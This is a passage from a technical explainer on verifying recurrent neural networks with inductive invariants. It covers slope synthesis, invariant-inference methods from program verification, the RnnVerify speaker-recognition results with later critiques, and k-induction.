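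The bound on b fails at step 1, where an input of 3 gives b' = 3 but the limit is 2. Raising b's slope to 3 fixes this but breaks the bound on a at step 3, where a' can reach 25. Slopes of 9 for a and 3 for b pass all three steps. Changing one slope can therefore invalidate another, but the example needs a slope of 3 for b.

The real network behaves quite differently from these bounds. With a constant input of 3, the pair (a, b) starts at (0, 0) and goes through

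(0, 3), (0, 6), (3, 9), (9, 9), (15, 3), (15, 0).

At first b grows by 3 per step, which makes a grow too. Because the update for b subtracts a, b soon falls back to 0. After that, a falls by 3 per step until both values are 0 at step 11 and the cycle starts again.

Other inputs can make a grow indefinitely, but b never exceeds 9. To see this, consider b' − a' after any step:

- If both sums are positive, b' − a' = 2x − 2a, which is at most 6.
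- If a' = 0, then a + b ≤ x ≤ 3, so b' is at most 3 + 3 = 6.
- If b' = 0, the difference is at most 0.

The difference is thus at most 6 after every step, and the next value of b is at most 6 + 3 = 9.

Since b stays small, a can't grow quadratically. Its largest possible value at step 5 is 21, which the inputs 3, 3, 3, −3, −3 produce, and after that the maximum rises by 3 per step. The least slopes leave far more room:

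| Last step T | Least slopes for a and b | Value of a allowed at step T | Largest real value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 and 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 and 3 | 75 | 21 |
| 10 | 30 and 3 | 300 | 36 |
| 20 | 60 and 3 | 1,200 | 66 |

Separate bounds on a and b don't capture the fact that a large a drives b to 0. When the verifier maximises b', it sets a to 0, and when it maximises a', it sets both a and b to their upper limits. The negative weight from a to b therefore has no effect on which slopes pass. Changing that weight from −1 to 0 would leave H⁺ and the least slopes the same. In the changed network, however, a constant input of 3 gives a the values 0, 0, 3, 9, 18, 30 and so on. This growth is quadratic, so no linear bound on a holds at every step. Because the template treats the two networks identically, its bounds have to cover both.

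The convergence test in *Splitting Compositions of Monotone Operators* has the same limitation. Qu, Wu and Chaffey (2026) collect bounds on how strongly an iterative algorithm's components affect one another into a nonnegative matrix, and prove that the algorithm converges if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. For some settings of the algorithm, they show that this condition is necessary to guarantee convergence on every problem with the same bounds. The algorithm can still converge on a particular problem when the condition fails.

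Adding the constraint b − a ≤ 6 to the invariant restores the lost relationship between a and b. Together with b ≤ 9, it gives a' ≤ a + 9 + 3, so every step preserves a linear bound on a with slope 12.

### How long a slope lasts

Even a slope that passes the step check forever may prove a fixed output limit only for a while. Suppose the output is the hidden value of neuron i and a failure means an output of at least θ. The property check is UNSAT as long as c_i + (H⁺α)_i(t−1) < θ, that is, as long as

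t < 1 + (θ − c_i)/(H⁺α)_i.

For the one-neuron network with θ = 16, a slope of 3 gives t < 5.33, so the proof holds for five steps. A slope of 4 gives t < 4.25, so it holds for four. If neuron i receives no memory value that can grow, (H⁺α)_i is 0 and the proof holds at every step.

In that network, the bound with slope 3 is exact, so the output can actually exceed the threshold once the proof expires. The output of the neuron h = ReLU(0.5m + x) always stays below 6, but with θ = 7 the smallest valid slope proves that it stays below θ only up to step 3. At step 4, the linear bound allows a memory value of 9 and an output of 7.5. Even with θ = 100, the proof lasts only 65 steps. A constant bound of 6 on the memory limits the output to 0.5·6 + 3 = 6, which proves that the output stays below both thresholds at every step.

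If the output combines several hidden values, the bound h ≤ αt gives a simple estimate of how long the property holds. Let u be the output weights with negative entries set to zero, and d the output's constant term. The property holds at least while d + (u·α)t < θ. The estimate also covers a comparison between two outputs, because their difference is another weighted sum. The bound loosens as t grows, and Jacoby and colleagues attribute their tool's weaker results on longer sequences to this loosening.

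In the two-neuron network, where ρ = 1, bounding each neuron separately gives no constant bound to use instead of a linear one. The slope for a also has to grow with the horizon, so the proof fails sooner. The smallest valid slopes allow a to reach 3T² at step T, which is below 100 only up to T = 5, or T = 6 if the last step check is dropped. In fact, a stays below 100 for 31 steps. With a slope of 3 for b, the verifier can prove that b stays below 10 only for the first three steps, although b stays below 10 in sequences of any length.

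## Finding the slopes and repairing a failed guess

The step check and the property check can only test a bound that has already been chosen. Jacoby and colleagues start with a guess and use the verifier's results to correct it. They loosen the bound if the step check is SAT, and tighten it if the step check is UNSAT but the property check is SAT.

### Binary search for one neuron

For a layer with one recurrent neuron, these corrections give a binary search for the upper slope:

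```
low, high := -M, M
while high - low ≥ ε:
    slope := (low + high) / 2
    if the step check is UNSAT:
        if the property check is UNSAT: return True
        high := slope
    else:
        low := slope
return False
```

M is a large constant and ε is a small one. Each round tests the slope halfway between `low` and `high`. If the step check returns SAT, `low` moves up to the tested slope. If the property check returns SAT, `high` moves down to it. The search for a lower slope works the same way in the opposite direction.

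The run below uses the one-neuron network with inputs between −3 and 3, a horizon of five steps, a failure threshold of 16 and M = 100.

| Round | Slope | Step check | Property check | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | SAT | Not needed | 0 to 100 |
| 2 | 50 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 50 |
| 3 | 25 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 25 |
| 4 | 12.5 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 6.25 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 6.25 |
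| 6 | 3.125 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Property proved |

The step check is UNSAT for slopes of at least 3. The property check is UNSAT for slopes below 3.25, because the largest output the bound allows at step 5 is four times the slope plus 3. The sixth guess falls between these limits, after eleven queries.

With a threshold of 15, the slope would have to be both at least 3 and below 3, so for ε = 0.01 the search returns False after 15 rounds. The property is false in this case, but a result of False only means that the search found no proof. The search also returns False for the neuron h = ReLU(0.5m + x) with a threshold of 7 over five steps. That property is true, because the output always stays below 6, but every valid linear bound is too loose to prove it. For h = ReLU(1.1m + x) over eleven steps, no slope passes the step check, so `low` climbs towards M until the gap between them closes.

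The search can also miss a slope that works. If the one-neuron network has a threshold of 15.01, a slope of 3 proves the property, but 3.0025 is too large. The last three guesses are about 3.0029, 2.9907 and 2.9968, and the search then stops because the gap between its bounds is below 0.01. A smaller ε would fix this but require more rounds.

### Choosing several slopes together

Jacoby and colleagues also give pseudocode for networks with several recurrent layers of one neuron each. It starts with very loose bounds and tightens them layer by layer, keeping a new bound only if it passes the step check. These starting bounds fail on their own two-layer example. The initial slopes are 2M and 3M, and this version multiplies them by t instead of t−1. At step 2 the memory values can therefore be 4M and 6M, and an input of 3 raises the second hidden value to 10M + 3. This exceeds the limit of 9M,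 so the procedure stops before tightening any bound. Finishing the first layer before starting the second avoids this. With a slope of 3 for the first neuron and the usual t−1, a slope of 15 for the second passes all five steps.

Neurons in the same layer have no such order. Each neuron's bound must be proved, but it is also an assumption in the proofs of the other neurons' bounds. Loosening a bound makes it easier to prove but makes the others harder to prove, as in the two-neuron network from the previous section.

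Jacoby and colleagues therefore choose all of a layer's slopes at once with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The main unknowns are an upper and a lower slope for each neuron. For every neuron and every time step, the constraints require the new hidden value to stay within the next step's bounds. The program minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes, which favours narrow intervals.

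For the two-neuron network, the lower slopes are 0. If α is the upper slope for a and β the upper slope for b, the constraints for three steps are:

| Time step | For the bound on a | For the bound on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ≤ α | 3 ≤ β |
| 2 | 3 + α + β ≤ 2α | 3 + β ≤ 2β |
| 3 | 3 + 2α + 2β ≤ 3α | 3 + 2β ≤ 3β |

The sum is smallest at α = 9 and β = 3. Each time step has its own row so that t is a known number in that row. If t were an unknown, αt would be a product of two unknowns and the program would not be linear.

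The whole-number unknowns are needed to handle the ReLUs. A lower bound on max(0, z) holds if either 0 or z is large enough, and an unknown that can only be 0 or 1 selects which of the two must meet the bound. Upper bounds don't need this, because max(0, z) is below a limit exactly when both 0 and z are. The example above therefore needs no whole-number unknowns and is an ordinary linear program.

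An MILP solver either returns valid slopes or proves that none exist. A long horizon adds many constraints, so Jacoby and colleagues suggest including only some of the time steps at first and adding more if the step check fails. Suppose T = 10 and the program for the two-neuron network starts with only step 1. The solver returns slopes of 3 and 3. If the verifier then reports a failure at step 10, adding that step gives slopes of 30 and 3, which pass at every step. If the verifier instead reports the earliest failing step each time, nine steps must be added before the slopes pass. Jacoby and colleagues found that solving these programs was never the bottleneck in practice.

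If the slopes pass the step check but don't prove the property, the method reruns the MILP with extra constraints that tighten every bound by at least a small ε. For instance, an upper slope of 7 must become at most 7 − ε.

Asking for tighter slopes helps only if the solver stopped early or had an objective other than minimising their sum. Suppose two sets of bounds both pass the step check. A state that satisfies both sets leads to a state that satisfies both, so we can keep the tighter version of each bound and the result still passes. One set of slopes is therefore tightest for every neuron at once, and minimising the sum finds it. In the example, no valid choice has α below 9 or β below 3. If the solver has already found the tightest slopes, the remedy has to be a different kind of bound.

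Jacoby and colleagues also describe a search that needs no MILP solver. It starts with arbitrary slopes and adjusts them one at a time, loosening a slope if the step check fails and tightening one if the property check fails. The slope to adjust can be chosen at random or by a heuristic. They observed that this search takes less computation than solving MILPs but tends to need more changes.

The two-neuron network shows why. Suppose the horizon is three steps, both slopes start at 0 and each increase is 4. The slope for b rises to 4. The slope for a must then be at least 11, so it rises to 12. Both bounds are now valid but loose. If the search tightens a's slope first, it can lower that slope only to 11. After it lowers b's slope to 3, it has to return to a's slope to lower it to 9.

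### What a counterexample to induction tells the search

When the step check is SAT, the verifier returns a counterexample to induction and the input that leads from this state to its successor. A valid invariant must either contain both states or exclude the first, but the counterexample doesn't show which.

For the one-neuron network with slope 2, the verifier might return m = 2 at step 2 with an input of 3. The next memory value is 5, above the limit of 4. The network can reach m = 2 at step 2, so any valid bound must include both states. In the two-layer example, however, the state that made the slope of 9 fail was unreachable, and the bound was true up to the horizon. There are four ways to respond.

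One way to repair the guess is to loosen the bound until it includes the second state, as the slope searches do. A looser bound makes the property check harder to pass, and in the two-layer example that check failed once the slope was large enough to pass the step check.

Another repair is to add a condition that excludes the counterexample's starting state. In the two-neuron network, b never exceeds 9, but the step check for b ≤ 9 is SAT because an input of 3 leads from a = 0 and b = 9 to b = 12. The condition b − a ≤ 6 from the previous section excludes this starting state. With both conditions, the verifier can prove that b stays below 10 forever. The snapshot network doesn't have to change, because b − a ≤ 6 is one more linear constraint on the memory values.

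Finding such a condition is the hard part. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for programs whose variables are true or false. Excluding only the state that the verifier returned can take exponentially many rounds, so practical algorithms exclude a whole group of similar states. A simple version in the paper widens the group as long as it contains no initial state and no state reachable in one step. This can exclude too much, because the group may contain a state that takes two steps to reach. The same problem can occur in the two-neuron network. The condition b − a ≤ 5 also excludes (0, 9), and it holds at the start and after any single step, but two inputs of 3 lead to (0, 6), which violates it.

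Feldman and colleagues prove that any algorithm that generalises from such queries needs exponentially many of them on some systems, even with unlimited computing power between queries. Their result concerns a much richer language of conditions than one slope per neuron, so it doesn't rule out an efficient search for the slopes, but it does suggest that no general method will find the extra conditions efficiently.

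A third response is to look further back with k-induction, which helps when the unwanted state has no sufficiently long safe history.

Finally, the state may be reachable. We can unroll the network up to that step and look for inputs that produce the memory value, but this brings back the computation that the invariant was supposed to avoid. If the step check returned the state, the bound is false, though the property may still hold. If the property check returned it, the property is false and the inputs are a counterexample. Jacoby and colleagues list finding a counterexample as one way for their process to end, but their pseudocode has no step that looks for one. A full description of the reachable hidden states would answer every such question, but Marzari and Marchesini note that this is at least as hard as computing the volume of inputs on which a network violates a property.

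### Houdini: start with too many conditions

Houdini is one of the simplest general methods in program verification for choosing among candidate conditions. Flanagan and Leino (2000) describe it in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, and built it to help programmers who didn't want to write annotations for a Java checker by hand. Houdini generates many candidate conditions from simple rules, such as "this variable is at least 0". It assumes all of them, runs the checker and removes every candidate that fails. Because the checker may have relied on a removed condition to prove others, Houdini repeats the check until nothing more fails.

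The process must end because the list shrinks in every round. The remaining candidates form the unique largest subset that the checker accepts. On an 11,000-line email client, the inferred annotations cut the checker's warnings from 1,250 to 545.

We can try the same procedure on the two-neuron network with a horizon of three steps. The candidate slopes are 8 and 9 for a, and 2 and 3 for b.

1. With all four assumed, b can be 3 after the first step, which breaks its slope of 2. Both bounds on a pass, as does the slope of 3 for b.
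2. Without the slope of 2 for b, a can reach 25 at step 3. This breaks a's slope of 8, whose limit is 24.
3. The remaining slopes, 9 for a and 3 for b, both pass.

The bound on a with slope 8 survives the first round only because it relies on a false bound on b. Houdini handles this dependence without an optimiser, but it can't find a slope that is missing from the list. Without a horizon, for example, it eventually removes every slope for a, but a slope of 12 survives if the list also contains b ≤ 9 and b − a ≤ 6.

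The candidates can come from any source, since the checker removes the bad ones. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version for ordinary programs in which a language model proposes the candidates and Houdini prunes them.

### ICE: learn from pairs of states

Houdini only removes conditions, while other methods build a new candidate each time from the counterexamples found so far. In these methods, a *learner* proposes an invariant and a *teacher*, which contains the verifier, returns a counterexample if the proposal fails. Garg, Löding and colleagues argue in *ICE* (2014) that earlier versions of this scheme had a basic flaw because their teachers could only label a state as one to include or one to exclude. After a failed induction step, the correct label is unknown, so these teachers picked one arbitrarily, and a wrong choice could rule out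 every valid invariant.

ICE stands for examples, counterexamples and implications. Its teacher can return a pair of states, which means that an invariant containing the first must also contain the second. The learner then either includes both or leaves out the first, usually by looking for the simplest condition that fits all the data. If its candidates always fit the data, it never proposes the same one twice, so it eventually finds a valid invariant if there are finitely many candidates and at least one is valid.

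For the one-neuron network with a threshold of 16, this could go as follows:

- A memory value of 13 at step 5 and an input of 3 produce an output of 16. The bound must exclude that state, so the slope must be below 3.25.
- A guess of 2 fails because m = 2 at step 2 can lead to m = 5 at step 3. The slope must therefore be either below 2 or at least 2.5.
- Suppose the learner tries 1. It fails because m = 0 at step 1 can lead to m = 3 at step 2. Every bound includes the starting state, so the slope must be at least 3.
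- A slope of 3.1 fits all of this and passes both checks.

The binary search uses only the SAT and UNSAT answers, not the states that come with them. Using the last pair, it could have raised `low` directly to 3.

However, slopes don't really need the freedom that ICE offers, because they have a single tightest valid set. A search that starts below that set can always respond to a failed step by including the second state. Garg and colleagues point out that earlier methods worked in settings like this, where candidates only grow and a pair effectively becomes an example to include. Pairs matter more when the invariant can combine conditions with "or", since there may then be no single tightest choice.

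The same group later trained decision trees on such data in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, and *LimICE* (2026) uses a language model as the learner. Feldman and colleagues show that pairs are still a weak source of information by constructing a family of systems on which every algorithm that learns only by testing whole candidates needs exponentially many queries. A simple algorithm that can also check whether a step from one set of states always ends in another set needs only polynomially many.

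### Farkas' lemma: solve for the coefficients

In *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* (2003), Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma leave the coefficients of the invariant as unknowns and derive the conditions under which it is inductive, so they don't have to guess.

They use Farkas' lemma. A solvable set of linear inequalities implies another linear inequality exactly when we can derive that inequality by multiplying the given ones by nonnegative numbers, adding them and, if necessary, loosening the constant. This reduces checking a statement about every possible state to checking whether suitable multipliers exist.

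In the one-neuron network, we assume m ≤ α(t−1) and x ≤ 3, and we want to conclude that x + m ≤ αt. Adding the two assumptions, each with multiplier 1, gives

x + m ≤ αt + 3 − α.

This implies the conclusion if α ≥ 3. The case where the ReLU outputs 0 only requires α ≥ 0, since t is at least 1. We can therefore find the smallest slope, α = 3, by algebra, without a search.

The lemma can also cover all time steps together. For neuron a in the two-neuron network, adding the bounds on a, b and −x gives

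a + b − x ≤ αt + βt + 3 − α − β.

Multiplying t ≤ T by β lets us replace βt with βT, and the conclusion follows if α ≥ 3 + β(T−1). The MILP's constraint for the last step gives the same condition.

The constraints in these examples stay linear because the memory values must have the same coefficients on both sides, which fixes the multipliers of their bounds. In general, the multiplier of the assumed invariant and the invariant's coefficients are both unknown, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. This would happen here if we left all the coefficients open in a condition that links a and b. Colón and colleagues can find every inductive invariant that consists of a single linear inequality, but report that combinations of several inequalities are too complex to solve exactly except for the smallest systems. Almost two decades later, *Scalable Linear Invariant Generation with Farkas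 Lemma* (2022) still names non-linear constraints and combinatorial explosion as the main obstacles.

The lemma applies to linear steps, so using it directly with ReLUs would require separate multipliers for each of the exponentially many combinations of active and inactive neurons.

### Which methods have reached recurrent networks

The binary search, the MILP and the one-at-a-time search were designed for RNNs. No published work seems to use Houdini, ICE or Farkas' lemma to find bounds on an RNN's hidden state. Jacoby and colleagues suggested adapting counterexample-guided and learning-based methods from program analysis, but later work on RNNs has mostly taken other approaches.

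*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) starts from the set of states in which the system should remain and works backwards through the network's layers. The candidate comes from the property, so there is no slope to search for. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) also uses inductive invariants for agents with recurrent networks, and solves the resulting constraints with bound propagation and MILP. Lin and Hong repair failed proofs by splitting intervals so that the ReLU is exact on each part. They split only at the time steps that contribute most to the result.

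The methods most similar to the general ones apply to controllers without memory. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) write a simple program that imitates a neural controller, then solve for the coefficients of a polynomial invariant. For a pendulum, the program is a weighted sum of the angle and the angular velocity. If the proof fails, counterexamples guide the search for a new program. The proof covers only the program, so the program has to monitor the network at run time and override any action that would take the system outside the invariant.

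In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) keep the network but require someone to supply the candidate invariant. They divide the candidate into regions, compute bounds on the network's output in each region, and check separately that the environment's next state stays inside the invariant. This method took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons, whereas checking the network and the environment in a single query timed out after an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56. Their algorithm can also prove that a candidate is not inductive, which avoids wasted attempts during a search to prove a bound that needs changing.

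## What the speaker-recognition experiments showed

In 2020 Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on speaker-recognition networks, which identify who is talking from a voice sample. The tool chooses its slopes with an MILP solver and sends its queries to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks. The results are the main evidence on how well linear bounds work for trained networks, although a later team disputed some of them.

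### The networks and the queries

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks on VCTK, a collection of English speech recordings. Each network takes 40 numbers as input per time step and outputs a score for each of 20 speakers. It has one or two recurrent ReLU layers, each with two, four or eight memory values, followed by five memoryless layers of 32 neurons each. Each network has about 220 neurons, at most eight of which have memory.

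The property was *adversarial robustness*, which means that no small change to the input changes the network's answer. Each query was built as follows:

1. Take one of 25 randomly chosen input vectors and repeat it at every time step.
2. Run the network up to the horizon T. Note which speaker has the highest score at step T and which comes second.
3. Let each of the 40 numbers move by up to 0.01 at every step.
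4. Ask whether the runner-up's score can reach the winner's at step T.

With 25 inputs, six networks and every horizon from 2 to 20, this gave 2,850 queries.

### Results by network

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 properties (67%). The other 931 queries were inconclusive, either because the network is vulnerable near that input or because the linear bounds were too loose. The median query took 5.39 seconds, but a few very slow queries raised the mean to 48.67 seconds. The slowest took 5,701 seconds, about an hour and a half.

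The table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, for which RnnVerify proved the property. The last column adds up these counts over all 19 horizons, so its maximum is 475.

| Memory values per recurrent layer | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 10 | T = 20 | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
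| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

RnnVerify proved 67% of the properties overall, but its success rate varied widely between networks. The two networks with two memory values per layer account for about half of the proofs. On the other four, RnnVerify proved 969 of 1,900 properties, or 51%. It did worst on the network with eight memory values in one layer, where it proved 25 properties at horizon 2, 5 at horizon 3 and 2 at each horizon from 4 onwards.

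Across all six networks, the number of proofs falls from 150 at horizon 2 to 90 at horizon 10, and then only to 87 at horizon 20. In a few places the count rises slightly as the horizon grows, which Jacoby and colleagues traced to numerical instability in the MILP solver or in the verification tools.

Running time depended more on the network than on the horizon. The network with a single layer of four memory values took more than half of the total time, and its average running time reached 481 seconds at horizon 18. The network with two layers of two memory values each averaged 31 seconds at horizon 7 but 15 seconds at horizon 20.

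Step checks took 85% of the time, even though they depend only on the recurrent layers, which have at most eight ReLUs. Jacoby and colleagues define the step check on the whole snapshot network, including the 160 neurons in the memoryless layers. If the tool passes the whole network to Marabou, leaving out the memoryless neurons might make it much faster.

### Why longer horizons are harder

Jacoby and colleagues blame the loosening of linear bounds over time, since the neurons' actual values usually don't grow much.

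For the neuron h = ReLU(0.5m + x), this effect can be large even with a tiny perturbation. Suppose x stays within 0.01 of 3. At step 20, the real memory value lies between 5.98 and 6.02. The tightest slopes that pass the step check for steps 1 to 20 are about 0.285 and 3.01, and they allow any memory value from 5.41 to 57.19. With a horizon of 2, the bounds at step 2 allow only 1.99 to 3.01, which is still wider than the real range of 2.99 to 3.01.

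The sudden drop in the eight-unit network may have another cause. If every neuron can receive a positive input contribution, the limit on the spectral radius of the positive recurrent weights falls from 2 at horizon 2 to 1.5 at horizon 3 and 1.33 at horizon 4. A layer with a spectral radius between 1.5 and 2 would therefore lose its slopes for nearly all inputs at horizon 3.

This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report the recurrent weights. It also fits poorly with the paper's description of the failures, in which linear bounds were too weak to make the property check UNSAT. That description suggests that RnnVerify did find valid slopes.

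### The comparison with unrolling

Akintunde and colleagues had implemented unrolling in a tool called RNSVerify. Technical restrictions prevented its use on the six main networks, so Jacoby and colleagues trained a smaller one with a single hidden layer for the comparison. RnnVerify and RNSVerify both returned UNSAT on every query up to horizon 20, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the horizon. For one query with a horizon of 180, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

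The comparison covers only one small network, though, and RnnVerify's speed on that network doesn't indicate how often the bounds are tight enough on larger ones.

### What the queries leave out

Each query compares only two of the 20 speakers. Suppose the top three scores are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. A proof that the second speaker can't overtake the first doesn't show that the third can't. Proving that the answer never changes would take 19 comparisons.

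The queries also concern only the final step, so the network may predict a different speaker earlier in the sequence. The winner is the speaker the network predicted for the unperturbed input, so a proof shows that this prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

Speech changes from moment to moment, but each test sequence repeats one random vector, apart from small perturbations. With such an input, the hidden state may settle, so these results don't show how the bounds would perform on recorded speech.

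The experiment also tested only very narrow layers, with at most eight memory values. The results got worse as layers got wider, and with eight values almost nothing could be proved beyond three steps.

### Star reachability on the same networks

Tran and colleagues reran the six networks in 2023 with the same 25 inputs and the same perturbation. Their method stores the possible hidden states at each step in a form called a *star set*:

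{c + λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ : Cλ ≤ d}

Here c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the λ's are coefficients that must satisfy linear constraints. All the neurons share these coefficients, so the set records how their values depend on one another.

Each time step changes the set in three stages:

- **Weights.** The recurrent matrix multiplies the centre and the directions. The constraints stay the same.
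- **Input.** The new input adds its own directions and coefficients.
- **ReLU.** If a neuron's sum z can be either negative or positive, the exact method splits the set into those two cases. The approximate method keeps one set. It introduces a new coefficient y for the neuron's output and requires y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the smallest and largest values of z. These constraints form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU.

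In the earlier pair of neurons, one adds the input to its memory value and the other subtracts it, with inputs between −3 and 3. Separate bounds allow both values to be 3 after the first step, which is impossible in the real network. The triangles give h₁ ≤ (x + 3)/2 and h₂ ≤ (3 − x)/2, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 3, which rules out that state. But if the second step also uses triangles, both values can be 3 after it, although in the real network the smaller of the two never exceeds 1.5.

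Tran and colleagues also checked whether *any* other speaker can overtake the winner, which is a harder question than those in the 2020 queries. The table gives the results at horizon 20 for the tightest version of their approximate method. They ran both tools on the same computer, and the times are averages per query.

| Memory values per recurrent layer | RnnVerify: proved | Star sets: proved | RnnVerify: seconds | Star sets: seconds |
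|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| 2, then 2 | 25 | 9 | 8.3 | 92 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | 151 | 0.13 |
| 4, then 2 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| 4, then 4 | 8 | 21 | 2.6 | 509 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 11 |

On the eight-unit network, star sets proved 17 properties and RnnVerify proved 2, so at least 15 of RnnVerify's 23 inconclusive answers were about true properties. On the network with a single layer of four units, all 13 of its inconclusive answers were. These results support the view that the linear bounds were too loose, at least for these networks.

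Over all horizons, the detailed results for the four larger networks add up to 1,666 proofs with star sets and 968 with RnnVerify. (The text of the paper gives 1,672 and 1,241, which understates the improvement.)

RnnVerify still has an advantage in how its running time changes with the horizon. For the network with two layers of four, the average time with star sets rose from 0.07 seconds at horizon 5 to 509 seconds at horizon 20, while RnnVerify's fell from about 6 seconds to under 3. A faster version of the star method estimates each neuron's range instead of computing it with linear programs. It took less than half a second per query on every network at horizon 20, but it proved fewer properties, including only 9 of 25 on the eight-unit network.

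### A disagreement about the small network

Tran and colleagues also applied their exact method to the small network from the comparison with RNSVerify. At horizon 20 it was about ten times faster than RNSVerify on average. It finished in under a second for most inputs, but for one input the number of star sets grew from 3 at horizon 5 to 4,181 at horizon 20, and the analysis took 378 seconds.

RnnVerify had proved the property for all 25 inputs at every horizon, but the exact method found that the network was not robust for 4 of them at horizon 5, 9 at horizon 10, 6 at horizon 15 and 12 at horizon 20.

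The difference between the two questions could account for this. A speaker other than the runner-up may have overtaken the winner, and the 2020 queries didn't rule that out. RNSVerify, whose method is exact, had also returned UNSAT on those queries. In the one counterexample Tran and colleagues describe in detail, the network's answer changes from speaker 1 to speaker 10, but they don't say whether speaker 10 was the runner-up.

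Tran and colleagues also report that when they raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still returned a proof for all 25 inputs. This result is harder to dismiss than their first observation, because such a large change to all 40 numbers at every step would normally alter some of the answers. They express concern about RnnVerify's results but don't identify a fault.

A wrong UNSAT answer is much harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, which is easy to check by running the network on the sequence and comparing the scores. The induction argument is sound, but an error in the code that builds the queries, or in the solver's arithmetic, could still produce a false proof. Until someone finds the cause, the 1,919 proofs are best treated as the output of a prototype, and the perfect scores of the two-unit networks need particular caution.

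### Wider networks and longer sequences

Since then, researchers have mostly worked on making step-by-step methods more precise, and the main question has been which ReLUs to treat exactly. Zhang and Xu rank the ReLUs from all layers and time steps by triangle area, −lu/2. They treat those with the largest areas exactly, up to a chosen limit, and use triangles for the rest. They illustrate the effect of this limit on a network with 10 hidden neurons over five steps.

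A large triangle may not affect the final answer, though, so Lin and Hong choose their splits by each neuron's estimated effect on the winning score. In 2026, they tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. The inputs were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, cut into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and pen strokes of handwritten digits, with 30 to 45 steps.

For each of 50 samples, the perturbation was increased until the method without splitting failed, and splitting was then tried at that size. For ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons on the photographs, splitting proved robustness for 25 of the 50 samples at length 8 but only 4 at length 32. With 16 hidden neurons, the number fell from 24 to 18. For networks with 64 hidden neurons on the pen strokes, it fell from 10 at length 30 to 3 at length 45.

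Lin and Hong attribute the decline to their fixed limit on the number of splits. In a longer sequence, the same number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. RnnVerify also has trouble with long sequences, but for a different reason. Lin and Hong didn't rerun the speaker-recognition queries, and their counts measure improvement over a baseline, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 results.

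Tests on speech have also become more realistic. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) perturbs the audio signal itself and measures the change in decibels. The verification then has to cover both the network and the steps that turn the signal into its inputs, which include squares and logarithms.

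## k-induction: assuming several safe steps instead of one

The step check often fails because of a state that the network could never have entered. In the two-neuron network, for example, the state a = 0, b = 9 makes the check for b ≤ 9 fail, but no step of that network ends in this state. *k-induction* takes into account how the network reached a state by assuming that the last k states were all safe, instead of only the last one.

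### The base case and the step case

Write I(s) if s is an initial state, R(s, s') if s' can follow s, and P(s) if s is safe. A k-induction proof establishes two formulas, in which ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies":

```
Base:  I(s_1) ∧ R(s_1, s_2) ∧ ... ∧ R(s_(k-1), s_k)
         ⇒  P(s_1) ∧ ... ∧ P(s_k)

Step:  P(s_1) ∧ ... ∧ P(s_k) ∧ R(s_1, s_2) ∧ ... ∧ R(s_k, s_(k+1))
         ⇒  P(s_(k+1))
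```

The base case concerns real runs from the start. In the step case, s_1 can be any safe state, reachable or not.

This proves safety by contradiction. Suppose some run reaches an unsafe state, and let s_n be the first one. The base case rules out n ≤ k, so at least k states come before s_n, and all of them are safe. The step case then implies that s_n is safe, which is a contradiction. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. Any proof that works for k also works for k+1, because any k+1 consecutive safe states end with k consecutive safe states.

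In the two-neuron network, k-induction with k = 2 proves b ≤ 9. The one-step proof needed b − a ≤ 6 as an extra condition, which someone had to find. With k = 2, this condition follows from the first of the two steps.

In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) introduced k-induction for digital circuits. They count from zero, so their "depth 2" assumes three safe states. Some applications had appeared earlier, but without a proper account of the method. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to neural networks that control computer systems.

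### The step query for a recurrent network

For an RNN, the step query consists of k+1 linked copies of the network. For j = 1, …, k+1,

h^j = ReLU(W x^j + H m^j + b) and m^(j+1) = h^j.

The first memory vector m^1 is an input that can take any value the known invariants allow. The constraints require the first k outputs to be safe, and the verifier looks for an unsafe output in the last copy. If the property is a bound on the memory values, k copies are enough, because m^1 is already the first of the k safe states. A single input t gives the time of the first copy, and the later copies use t+1, t+2 and so on.

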